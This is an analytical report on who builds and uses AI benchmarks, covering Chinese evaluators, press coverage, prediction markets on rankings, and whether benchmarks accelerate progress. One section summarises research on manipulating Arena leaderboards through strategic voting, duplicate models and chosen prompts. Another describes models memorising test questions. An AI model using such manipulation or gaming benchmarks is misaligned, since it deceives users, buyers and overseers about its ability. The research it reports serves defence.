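Benchmarks from universities can have commercial ties too. Researchers at Tsinghua and Zhipu, a developer that grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory, built AlignBench, a test of Chinese conversation. When AlignBench was released, Zhipu's ChatGLM ranked first among the Chinese models, behind two versions of GPT-4. Like the result for OpenAI's o3 on HealthBench, this doesn't by itself show bias, but readers should know who wrote the questions.

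SuperCLUE is privately run and grew out of a volunteer community that had made Chinese language tests since 2019. It regularly replaces its questions. It also ranks foreign models, and OpenAI's o1 came first in its review of 2024. Chinese developers and news sites often quote its results. There seems to be no public breakdown of its income, so outsiders can't tell how much comes from companies it ranks.

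| Evaluator | Owner and funding | What it tests | Foreign models | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlagEval | BAAI, with public funding | Language, images, video, reasoning | Ranked | Developers, researchers, press |
| OpenCompass | Shanghai AI Laboratory, with public funding | Language, images, reasoning; free harness | Ranked | Developers, researchers |
| CAICT | Institute under the industry ministry, which also does work for companies | Compliance with standards, industry uses, general ability | In some benchmarks | Developers seeking certificates, business buyers |
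| C-Eval | University research groups | Chinese exam questions | Ranked | Developers, researchers |
| SuperCLUE | Private | General ability in Chinese | Ranked | Developers, press |

### How registration creates demand for tests

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. Each provider needs test results to support its application, regardless of how its model ranks.

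TC260-003, a technical document that a national standards committee issued in February 2024, explains what to test. A provider needs at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of privacy. The provider also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should answer.

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
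|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 1,000 questions | At least 900 acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 285 refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 15 refused |

Without the last check, a model could pass by refusing anything related to politics. But the samples are small enough for luck to affect the result. A model that refuses 93% of forbidden questions in the long run would still have roughly a one in ten chance of refusing at least 285 out of 300.

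Providers can do the assessment themselves or hire someone else, so the rule creates work for testing companies as well as for developers' own staff. A provider that writes its own questions has a reason to make them easy. Regulators partly address this by running their own checks, but they don't publish those questions or the models' scores, so outsiders know that a registered service passed but not by how much.

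In 2025 China turned these requirements into a national standard, GB/T 45654. Another 2025 standard, GB/T 45288.2, covers measures and methods for testing large models more generally. In 2024 the government had set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026. Companies can use the certificates as publicity even where a standard is voluntary. When the China Electronics Standardization Institute, another body under the industry ministry, ran its first tests of large models in December 2023, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and 360 all announced that they had passed.

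Registration probably encourages tests of forbidden content more than tests of ability. Before launching a chatbot, a company has to show that it avoids forbidden political content, but not that it is competent in subjects such as chemistry.

### Are public builders more trustworthy?

The case for public builders is strongest for tests that have to last. TREC has run for more than 30 years, while many private benchmarks saturate within months and lose their maintainers soon after. A public agency can also test a small company as carefully as a large one, because it doesn't need either as a customer.

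Public funding can be unstable, though. NIST's *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026) warns that the agency can't yet predict how much human assessment it will be able to support. Governments also struggle to hire. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies can pay several times that. Partly for this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* argues against relying entirely on governments, which may lack the expertise and speed to keep up.

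Political pressure can change what an agency studies without changing any score. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had removed references to AI safety and fairness from its agreement with outside partners and had asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". The pressure is more direct in China, where the state funds the main laboratories, decides what chatbots may say and can refuse to register a service.

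The influence of national interest is harder to detect than a company's payment, because evaluators may sincerely believe that the abilities their own country leads in matter most. CAISI and BAAI could test for it by running the same ten downloadable models, five from each country, on a set of questions contributed by both. If CAISI's questions favoured the American models and BAAI's favoured the Chinese ones, that would show that the choice of questions was affecting the ranking. Neither side would have to share a secret model or trust the other's computers.

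## How do the press, investors, governments and buyers of AI use the results?

Most people hear about a benchmark score second-hand, from a news report or an analyst's note. Each retelling tends to be shorter than the last, and the test conditions are often the first detail omitted.

When Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, it announced that Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing on each question, had scored 45.1% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Google added in brackets that the model could run code and that ARC Prize had verified the result. ARC Prize put the cost at about $77 per puzzle, while the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% at about 81 cents per puzzle.

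Fortune (2025) repeated the 45.1% and Google's word "unprecedented" but left out the note about running code. It also reported that Gemini 3 led Arena with a record "comprehension and context score". Arena ranks models by which answers users prefer and has no such score.

The news also reached investors without the scores. Analysts at D.A. Davidson cite "preliminary tests and benchmark scores" in LongPort's *The Google Gemini 3 model has gained market recognition*, and economists at National Australia Bank credit "rave reviews" in The Nightly's *Google roars back*. A reader could not learn from these descriptions that the best score came from a mode that cost almost 100 times as much per puzzle as the ordinary model, or that Artificial Analysis had measured a weakness. When Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining,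 compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In 2026, news reports similarly left out the test conditions behind GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when they compared it with an older model's score from a different harness.

### How closely does the press follow companies?

A 2018 study by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of six British news outlets found that nearly 60% of articles on AI were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. These shares may have changed since chatbots became popular.

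Baack and colleagues summarise two later studies that disagree somewhat. Nielsen concluded that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that journalists often take their claims about the technology at face value. Magalhães and Smit read AI stories in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*, and found that journalists didn't necessarily fuel hype. The newspapers treated AI's impact as inevitable but its direction as open to dispute.

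Neither study was specifically about benchmark scores. But a reporter writing on launch day has little to rely on except the developer's figures, because outside evaluators may need days or weeks to run their own tests. The reporter could still ask which model version produced the score, how many attempts the model had and what the run cost.

### Share prices and fundraising

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose by nearly 7% the day after the Gemini 3 launch before closing up 3% at a record $292.81. No one can say how much of this the scores caused, because favourable reviews appeared at the same time and Berkshire Hathaway had disclosed a large stake in Alphabet a few days earlier.

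Startups also use scores to attract attention before raising money. In March 2024 Cognition introduced its coding agent Devin with a score of 13.86% on a random quarter of the problems in SWE-bench. The previous best for a model working without help was 1.96%. The next month investors reportedly valued the company at $2 billion. They had surely seen demonstrations too, so the score was at most one of their reasons.

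### Betting on first place

Prediction markets link money to rankings much more directly. *TOPMODEL* sets the terms of a contract on Kalshi, a US exchange, that pays $1 if a named model ranks first on Arena at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a given date. Someone who buys 10,000 contracts at 20 cents each spends $2,000 and receives $10,000 if that model ranks first.

The contract uses a ranking that allows for margins of error, so several models can share first place. It breaks ties by higher raw score, then by more votes, then by earlier release date. A difference too small to show which model is better can therefore decide who gets paid.

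Raab (2025) reported that trading on AI prediction markets reached about $20 million that August. A day trader made $10,000 in a few hours by betting against GPT-5 after noticing that others were misreading a ranking site. By April 2026, trading in Polymarket's market on the top model had reached $11.77 million, according to DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April*. The equivalent November markets drew about $1.95 million on two exchanges, with Google at 97% on Polymarket (DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model*). These totals cover different markets and periods, so they don't show whether interest is falling.

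Other contracts use other leaderboards, including one that settles on 31 December 2026 on the coding average of LiveBench, which regularly rewrites its questions to prevent memorisation. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led in August with 85.99, about two points ahead of OpenAI's best model. Traders priced an Anthropic win at close to 60 cents, while a panel of eight experts put its chance at 35%.

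If a company without a contract comes first, all nine contracts pay nothing. One such company, Abacus.AI, helped create LiveBench and had the fifth-placed model, with a score of 82.47. There is no sign that it has favoured its own model, but its dual role as co-creator and competitor is relevant to traders.

People who know a result early can profit in these markets. Developers' staff know release dates and may see private Arena results before launch. The Information reported that four Polymarket accounts made over $13,000 betting that OpenAI would release a model by 13 December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. OpenAI later fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* adds that the data company Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts. Those trades were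 on release dates, not evaluation results, and a suspicious pattern isn't proof of inside knowledge.

Prosecutors have also become involved. In 2026 they charged a Google security engineer with making more than $1 million on Polymarket by using inside information about what people were searching for (ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026)). At least one market on Arena scores bans employees of the leaderboard and anyone with important non-public information, according to Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?*

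### Could a trader move the ranking?

A trader betting on a leaderboard with public voting might try to change the result instead of predicting it. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of doing this on a public dataset of more than 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models.

The first is strategic voting. The manipulator votes for the favoured model whenever it appears, and otherwise for the worse of the two models, which drags down strong rivals. With up to 10,000 extra votes, this rule moved models up by as many as 15 places. A slower method that recalculated the scores after every vote moved them up by as many as 20. Model names are hidden during voting, but the researchers could identify open-weight models from their answers with over 80% precision. For commercial models, their method was right at least roughly 40–50% of the time, well above chance.

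The second method is to add irrelevant models. Suppose model B beats model A in 55% of their contests, A beats a weak model C in 78%, and B beats C in 70%. If every pair has the same number of contests, Arena's statistical method ranks models by average win rate.

| Models on the leaderboard | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 61.5% | 62.5% | B |
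| A, B, C and a copy of C | 67% | 65% | A |

A takes the lead although no voter has changed their mind. In the real data, adding ten copies of the most helpful model usually moved a model up one to seven places, and in one case from 19th to fourth.

The third method is to choose prompts that suit the favoured model, for instance by always writing in a language it handles well. This method may be the hardest to detect, because the manipulator can vote honestly. Combining the methods raised models by as many as 45 places.

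These results probably overstate the danger to the prediction markets. The experiments used stored votes, and the markets pay out on first place, where models were harder to move. To prevent manipulation, Arena filters out answers that reveal a model's name. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes an attack that its researchers reported to Arena in August 2024, and they helped Arena develop countermeasures. There seems to be no documented case of anyone shifting an AI ranking to win a bet. Exchanges could make an attempt less attractive by settling contracts on a model's average score over several weeks.

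### Official indices and laws

Stanford's AI Index, an annual report that governments and journalists often cite, relies heavily on scores that others have published. The 2025 edition took scores from leaderboards, public databases, and companies' papers and product announcements, and said it assumed the companies' figures were accurate. The editors drop some benchmarks once top models score near the maximum, and add newer ones.

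Collecting published scores is a practical way to cover a large field, but an index built this way misses any bad results that companies leave out. A simple improvement would be to mark every score as first-party or third-party in the chart itself.

For the International AI Safety Report, about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio review published research on what AI can do and what risks it creates. They have no fixed list of benchmarks, so they can choose the evidence that suits each question and explain its limits, but readers can't follow one consistent set of scores from year to year. In the 2026 edition, they warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release don't reliably predict how a system will behave in use.

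Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators assess with benchmarks and other methods. Article 55 then requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The Act does not name specific benchmarks or set a passing score.

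That vagueness is sensible, because a benchmark named in a law could be saturated before the law took effect. But it leaves room for argument about which tests count, so the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The amount of computation is a crude guide to danger, but a developer can't lower it by changing the prompt, as it could with a benchmark score.

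### Do alarming results help developers?

A result that sounds like bad news for a developer can also be good publicity. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that evidence that a model is good at hacking or scheming supports the developer's claim to be close to very powerful AI. Developers can encourage such findings through the access they give evaluators and the results they put in system cards.

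Leicht thinks the media add to the problem, because a test showing that a model schemes in 1% of cases makes almost as good a headline as one showing 50%. Evaluators therefore gain little attention by measuring how often bad behaviour happens in realistic conditions. If developers release models after frightening results and nothing goes wrong, people also learn to ignore such results. Leicht wants evaluations to end in a clear recommendation, ranging from unrestricted release to no release.

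He also objects that some funders support both evaluators and the policy groups that want to make evaluation compulsory. He thinks evaluators should sell a technical service, and organisations that don't benefit from it should decide when it is needed.

Leicht describes plausible incentives but doesn't count how often developers publicise alarming results. Developers also have reasons to avoid such results, because a high score for dangerous abilities can oblige them to add expensive safeguards or attract the attention of regulators. Unexciting findings can also get wide press coverage, as did METR's 2025 report that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. A better test of Leicht's claim would compare all the results in system cards with the ones developers repeat in press releases and interviews.

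### Who should have to prove what?

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence argue that evaluators do harm. They think a company whose work might cause human extinction should have to prove that the work is safe before continuing. Testing for dangerous abilities, they say, reverses the burden of proof, because the company can continue unless someone else shows that a particular model is dangerous. They add that testing attracts money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for laws, and that evaluators avoid criticising companies for fear of losing access.

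Britain's AI Security Institute has said its tests are not comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to declare any system safe. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said in a published plan that it assumes regulations will require outside audits and action on worrying results. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, has said she wouldn't describe its earlier work with developers as meaningful oversight.

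Their main defence is that legislators can't easily require a test that doesn't exist yet. Evaluators can develop methods now, and their findings may persuade governments to act. Defenders also point out that in most countries a new product is legal until somebody makes the case for restricting it, so evaluators didn't put the burden of proof on the public. American drug law took decades to reach its present form. Congress didn't require manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe until 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

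An evaluator can also ask the developer for proof, as METR did in its October 2026 review, which concluded that Anthropic's evidence didn't rule out dangerous misalignment. But METR had no power to stop Anthropic from using or selling its models. The critics are therefore right that testing alone restrains nobody, but that is a reason to give the results legal force, which would still require evaluators.

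### Why companies test models themselves

No public benchmark can tell a company which AI model best suits its own documents, rules and costs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Investing in Vals* that a model can do very well on a leaderboard and still struggle with messy work that takes many steps. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, which invested in Vals AI, so they benefit if businesses agree, but the point is sound.

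Suppose a furniture shop wants AI to draft replies to 10,000 customer emails a week. About 5% are claims for damaged goods. Its staff could run a private test like this:

1. They collect 200 old emails and remove personal details. They include 40 damage claims, many more than a random sample would contain, because those mistakes are expensive.
2. Two experienced employees write down what each reply must do, and settle any disagreements.
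3. They give two models the same emails, instructions and returns policy.
4. They grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them.
5. They estimate what the mistakes would cost, at $2 for an ordinary email and $60 for a damage claim.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary emails correct | 152 of 160 (95%) | 144 of 160 (90%) |
| Damage claims correct | 24 of 40 (60%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
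| Expected mistakes per week | 675 | 1,025 |
| Expected cost of mistakes per week | $12,950 | $6,400 |

Model A makes fewer mistakes, so it would probably win on a leaderboard, but Model B would cost the shop about half as much. The gap on damage claims is too large to be likely by chance, though chance could explain the gap on ordinary emails. The shop might do better still by using Model A for ordinary emails and leaving damage claims to its staff, if it can reliably tell the two apart.

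The shop should then have employees approve the drafts for a few weeks before any go out automatically. After that, it should record requests and replies, grade a sample and watch for complaints. It should also rerun the 200 emails whenever the developer changes the model.

A firm without the staff to test AI itself can hire an outside assessor such as Vals AI or Artificial Analysis, which both sell private tests. In *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, Wang (2026) presents in-house testing as a competitive advantage. That makes sense for a company whose product depends on AI, since its rivals can read the same public leaderboards. A small law firm would probably get more from an outside expert than from doing its own testing.

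### Who owns the testing tools?

Several companies sell software for building private tests and monitoring live systems. There seems to be no reliable figure for the size of this market, partly because the same products often do other jobs and many firms use free software. The prices buyers have paid give some idea of its value.

| Tool maker | Main use | What happened | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
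| Weights & Biases | Tracking training runs, testing and monitoring AI applications | Cloud company CoreWeave bought it in 2025 | Reportedly $1.7 billion |
| Humanloop | Managing and testing prompts | Anthropic hired its founders and much of its team in August 2025 | Undisclosed |
| Statsig | Comparing versions of a product on live users | OpenAI announced the purchase in September 2025 | $1.1 billion in shares |
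| Promptfoo | Testing prompts and looking for security flaws | OpenAI announced the purchase in March 2026 | Undisclosed |

Anthropic said it had not bought Humanloop's software or other assets, so that deal was closer to hiring a team than buying a company. CoreWeave doesn't develop leading models, but it rents computers to companies that do, including OpenAI.

Ownership by a developer matters less for a tool than for a public ranking, because the tool's customers write the questions and see the answers. Promptfoo's code is also open, and OpenAI promised to keep it open, so outsiders can check whether it treats rival models fairly. The main weakness is the default grader, which was an OpenAI model even before the sale. Customers who never change that setting have an OpenAI model grading rival models' answers. OpenAI might also support its own new models first, or use a hosted service to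 learn which tasks rival models fail.

A buyer can reduce these risks by grading a sample with a second company's model and checking some answers by hand. It should also keep its test cases in a format that other tools can read, in case its vendor shuts down. Humanloop shut down its service in September 2025, a few weeks after its team joined Anthropic, and its customers had to move their tests elsewhere.

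## Do new benchmarks speed up AI progress?

Some people who worry about AI think that publishing a hard new test can do harm by helping developers build the ability it measures sooner than they otherwise would. For example, if models master a published accounting test in June but would have reached the same skill in October without it, the test brought that skill forward by four months. The claim is hard to check because nobody can observe when models would have reached the skill without the test.

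Some score increases don't count as progress. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls contamination "benchleaking", and uses "benchmaxxing" for tuning a model towards a benchmark without using its questions. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, an older programming test, and their reference solutions, although neither was in its input. Its average across 20 benchmarks was 85.2%, the highest of four models. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, its average fell to 68.6%, the lowest of the four. That correction is harsh, since the model could probably have solved some of those questions without having seen them before.

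A test can also speed up progress on one ability while slowing it on another. If a test leads a developer to move 20 engineers from translation to accounting, its models get better at accounting sooner but at translation later, and AI as a whole may progress no faster.

### How a test could help developers

A shared test lets researchers see quickly which ideas work. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, researchers adopted dropout and batch normalisation, two techniques for training neural networks, because they improved results on the image benchmark ImageNet.

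If software can mark a benchmark's answers, developers can train models on similar tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 tasks for training AI agents to work through a computer's command line, a skill that the benchmark Terminal-Bench tests. The researchers checked these tasks for overlap with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks. A benchmark can therefore influence training even if none of its questions leak.

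Rankings also give companies a reason to spend money on the tested ability, and sometimes a reason to cheat. *Data-Centric Governance* (2023) describes a team that cheated in the ImageNet contest in 2015, when beating the previous leaders had become prestigious. The organisers banned the team.

### ImageNet

ImageNet is the usual example of a benchmark that changed a field. In its annual contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program made an error if the right category wasn't among its five guesses.

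| Year | Winner | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A program without deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% |

These figures come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained person's error rate at about 5%. The improvement wasn't just memorisation. *Position* (2025) reports that when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set in 2019, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking held.

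Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* and describes the deep learning revolution as a triumph for them. The researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that without benchmarks like ImageNet, "it may have been many more years before the community embraced deep learning". Many researchers had looked down on the approach, and it took a striking result on a test they understood to change their minds.

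The ImageNet contest may have sped up AI progress, but its error rates can't prove it. The contest had already run for two years when AlexNet won by about 11 percentage points, and the closest rival's error rate was still not far below the winning rate from 2010. The shared benchmark had led to little improvement until AlexNet used a better method.

The contest also supplied 1.2 million labelled training images, and deep learning needs a lot of data, so nobody can tell how much of the progress came from the test and how much from the images. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook Hardt co-wrote, lists growing datasets, more computing power, benchmarks and shared code together as the perceived main drivers of progress.

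Computing power is another possible cause. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, reproduce an OpenAI chart in which the computing used for major AI results doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. ImageNet may have been one reason for that increase. Dotan and Milli argue that ImageNet also led the field to judge methods in settings with plentiful data and computing, where deep learning does best.

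*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that by 2014 the error rate for classifying images had fallen by a factor of 4.2, but the error rate for a second task in the same contest, which also required locating the object, had fallen by a factor of only 1.7. Both tasks were public targets, so publishing a test doesn't determine how fast an ability improves.

### The case for holding tests back

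In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, a February 2026 forum discussion about whether AI capability benchmarks do more good than harm, Michael Dickens calls faster AI development "the biggest con by far". Dickens thinks that benchmarks attract investment by making progress easier to see, and that they help companies learn how to build more powerful systems.

The FrontierMath dispute is a concrete example of this worry, because many of the mathematicians had written problems without knowing that OpenAI would be able to use them. Critics pointed out that access matters even if a developer never trains on the questions. An outside tester gives a company one score for its finished model, after most of the work is over, but a company that holds the questions can test dozens of small experimental models on them and keep whichever changes raise the score. OpenAI denied doing this for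 o1 or o3.

Some critics have similar concerns about METR's time horizon. They see it as close to the worst target a developer could adopt, because it rewards models for working independently for long periods on tasks that include AI research.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, is sceptical that test results will change policy. Responding to a new benchmark in *I do admit, it’s not obvious developing this is helping?*, Elmore saw "no AI Safety benefit" in it and argued that scientific findings can't replace advocacy. If Elmore is right, the benchmark would do more harm than good even if it sped up AI progress only slightly.

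### An evaluator that withheld material

The clearest stated policy comes from ARC Evals, as METR was called in 2023. When it published a report on what AI agents could do, it removed complete test transcripts and detailed accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. Its *Managing risks of our own work* explains that such research might make it easier to build dangerous agents.

The developer of Auto-GPT, an early program that lets a language model pursue a goal by itself, said a description of ARC Evals' tests in GPT-4's system card had inspired him. ARC Evals thought someone would soon have built a similar program anyway, partly because another agent tool, LangChain, had appeared independently.

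ARC Evals thought publishing more would probably reduce risk, but it withheld some material as a precaution because some reviewers had serious concerns. It offered to consider researchers' requests for more access and planned to share some of the material with developers and policymakers.

METR later became more open. In its *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, it released the test environments for a set of AI research tasks, along with human experts' results and the agents' transcripts. It still keeps many other tasks private, but mainly to keep them out of training data. For the same reason, METR's *Bounty*, which invited outsiders to write tasks, asked them to keep instructions and solutions off the public web. No major evaluator now seems to withhold tasks mainly to avoid speeding up AI.

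### The replies

A common reply is that developers don't need outsiders' tests. A participant in *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain* suggests that the leading companies already have many internal benchmarks, so a public one mostly helps everyone else see what is happening. Developers also buy training tasks in large numbers, which suggests they would pay for a useful benchmark if nobody published one. This reply is strongest for coding, where developers have obvious commercial reasons to improve, and weaker for an ability that no company had thought to measure.

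A METR researcher, speaking personally, has argued that companies already aim to build AI that improves itself, while the public doesn't realise this might soon be possible. If METR's time-horizon metric were mainly driving investment, the researcher argued, companies would ask METR how to improve their agents, and leaked plans would include targets such as a 16-hour horizon by a certain date. The researcher saw no sign of either. METR had also tried to limit the competition by not publishing a leaderboard and not colour-coding models by company.

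The most detailed reply is Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). Christiano, who had encouraged ARC Evals' work from the start, makes what he calls a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about AI's abilities are five to ten times the harm from speeding up AI progress. He expects the information to matter more to governments and the public than to AI researchers, who already know the models well.

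Part of his argument is about timing. He estimates that speeding up AI by one day now, through better agents, would slow later progress by about half a day, because developers would already have made the easiest improvements. He also thinks a day of preparation is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, so the half day gained later would make up for the day lost now. But he considers anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable for the later slowdown, and at 0.2 days the gain would offset only 40% of the loss.

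Christiano's argument also depends on people acting on what they learn. A participant in *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* doubts that they will, because Anthropic and OpenAI released models that might have crossed important danger thresholds. That is a good reason to doubt that a test result alone will stop a release, but weaker evidence that results achieve nothing, since a developer may still have to add safeguards if its model scores high. Jim Babcock, replying to Elmore, adds that experts use evaluations to understand the situation themselves.

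### Steering instead of speeding up

If a benchmark can steer developers towards an ability, a well-chosen one could steer them towards safety or neglected uses. Dave and colleagues included this kind of steering in their simulation of the evaluation ecosystem. Their simulated benchmarks give reasoning and coding more weight than users' needs justify, and at times give communication and safety too little, so a company that follows the scores invests in the wrong mix of abilities. The simulation only illustrates the mechanism and doesn't show how strong it is.

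*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that AI systems may still be poor at learning continually over long periods partly because no strong benchmark tests this. But researchers may also have built few such tests because the systems aren't yet good enough to be worth comparing.

People who want to steer developers with benchmarks have to accept that benchmarks can influence what developers build, but they can reasonably claim that the effect varies. A new coding test may have little effect because companies already work hard on coding. A test of food assistance advice, or of a language with few speakers, could make more difference because fewer developers would have built one themselves. But developers also have less reason to spend money on improving their results on such a test, unless customers or regulators care about them.

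### What the scores show

Scores usually rise quickly after a test comes out, but this would happen even if the test had no effect on progress, because test builders choose questions that current models fail and models keep improving. Suppose a model scores 5% on a new test whose questions are all equally hard, and its ability then rises at a constant rate that multiplies its odds of answering each question correctly by about 2.7 every three months. Under the item response formula that CAISI uses, its scores at three-month intervals would be 5%, 13%, 28%, 51%, 74% and 89%. Progress appears to speed up after the launch, even though ability rises at the same rate throughout.

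Results on the coding test DeepSWE suggest that much of such a rise can reflect real improvement. When the test came out in May 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 24%, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that by November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on 89 of the tasks and 68.0% on altered versions of them with different requirements or starting code.

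The score therefore rose by 60 points on the original tasks, and was still 44 points above K2.6's after the changes. The two models were tested under different conditions and on different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough. But tuning to the exact tasks probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

This doesn't show that DeepSWE caused it. Coding scores were already rising fast on other tests, such as SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. People could easily mistake the effect of those models for the effect of a benchmark released around the same time.

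Comparing tested abilities with similar untested ones would help show whether benchmarks speed up progress, but untested ones are hard to find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete grew at broadly similar rates in nine areas. This fits the idea that general improvements matter more than any one test, but all nine areas had benchmarks, so the finding doesn't show whether untested abilities improve more slowly.

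Abilities also tend to rise together. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that its benchmarks shared. Adjusting for models' release dates lowered this to 59.6%, but the estimates were uncertain enough that the drop may not be real.

Nobody seems to have systematically asked developers whether a new test changed their plans. One employee of a leading developer has said that outsiders exaggerate how much AI companies care about benchmarks, and that METR's test had nothing to do with their employer's interest in long tasks. Purchase records would be better evidence. If a company started buying many more tasks in a benchmark's format soon after the benchmark was released, that would suggest the benchmark had influenced the company.

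### A study that could separate cause from coincidence

A funder could commission tests of 20 comparable abilities and publish ten, chosen at random. It would keep the other ten secret, along with a second set of questions for each published test. After a year, researchers would run all the secret questions on old and new downloadable models, using their own computers so that no developer saw the questions.

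Suppose scores on the secret questions rose from 10% to 60% for the published subjects and from 10% to 45% for the others. Publication would then have added 15 points, or about five months' progress at the slower rate if scores rise steadily. With 100 questions in each set, the study would need 3,000 questions, which would cost about $3.6 million at $1,200 each.

Builders tend to choose subjects where progress is likely anyway, and selecting subjects at random avoids this bias. New questions prevent direct memorisation, but models might still do better because they had practised the format. Researchers could reduce that advantage by giving every model similar practice before the final test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to do this without a separate training set. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers a method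 for putting tests of different difficulty on one scale, so that gains on hard and easy tests can be compared.

The study could easily miss a small effect. If gains typically varied by 15 points from subject to subject, the difference between the two groups of ten would have to be about 14 points to be statistically significant. Progress on a published subject might also raise scores on the secret ones, which would hide part of the effect. And developers might ignore ten new benchmarks from an unfamiliar team.

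### Questions, scoring code or results

A new benchmark's effect on AI progress probably depends on what its builder releases. If the builder publishes only results, companies learn who is ahead and investors may respond, but developers can't run the test on their experimental models. Still, the Auto-GPT case suggests that describing a test can spread an idea.

Publishing the questions gives developers much more help. They can study their models' failures, write similar tasks and test each new version as often as they like. Publishing the scoring code as well adds little if the test is multiple-choice. For tests of office work, though, a grader that agrees with experts may be the hardest part to build, and a developer could use it to reward a model in training on thousands of new tasks.

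*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests a compromise for tests that contain dangerous information or might leak into training data. The developer that built the test would share it privately with other developers, governments and outside evaluators, and perhaps publish a small, roughly random sample. This would help people check the results, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone worried that tests speed up AI progress, because the companies building the most capable models would get the whole test.

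## What do credit raters, testing laboratories and exam publishers teach about independence?

Other industries have dealt with paid evaluators for much longer than AI has. Their experience suggests that who chooses the evaluator matters at least as much as who pays.

### Credit raters before 2008

Credit rating agencies rate how likely a borrower is to repay. Until about 1970, investors paid for the ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. The big agencies then switched to issuer-pays, in which the borrower chooses and pays the agency. A common explanation is that photocopiers had let investors share ratings without paying, much as businesses now use public AI rankings for free.

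Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages and sold slices of the bundles as securities. A bank could show its plan to several credit rating agencies, get provisional ratings and pay only for the ones it liked. Investors usually didn't hear about the others. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that a bank that didn't get the top rating, AAA, from one agency went to another. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating.

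Shopping for ratings inflates them even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each have a 30% chance of mistakenly rating a doubtful security AAA, and their mistakes are unrelated. At least one will do so 66% of the time, and the bank will publish that rating. Meta had a similar advantage when it tried 27 variants on Arena. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) showed with a mathematical model that shopping does more harm when assets are complicated, because honest raters then disagree more. Evaluators probably also disagree more about an AI model's risks than about its score on a mathematics test.

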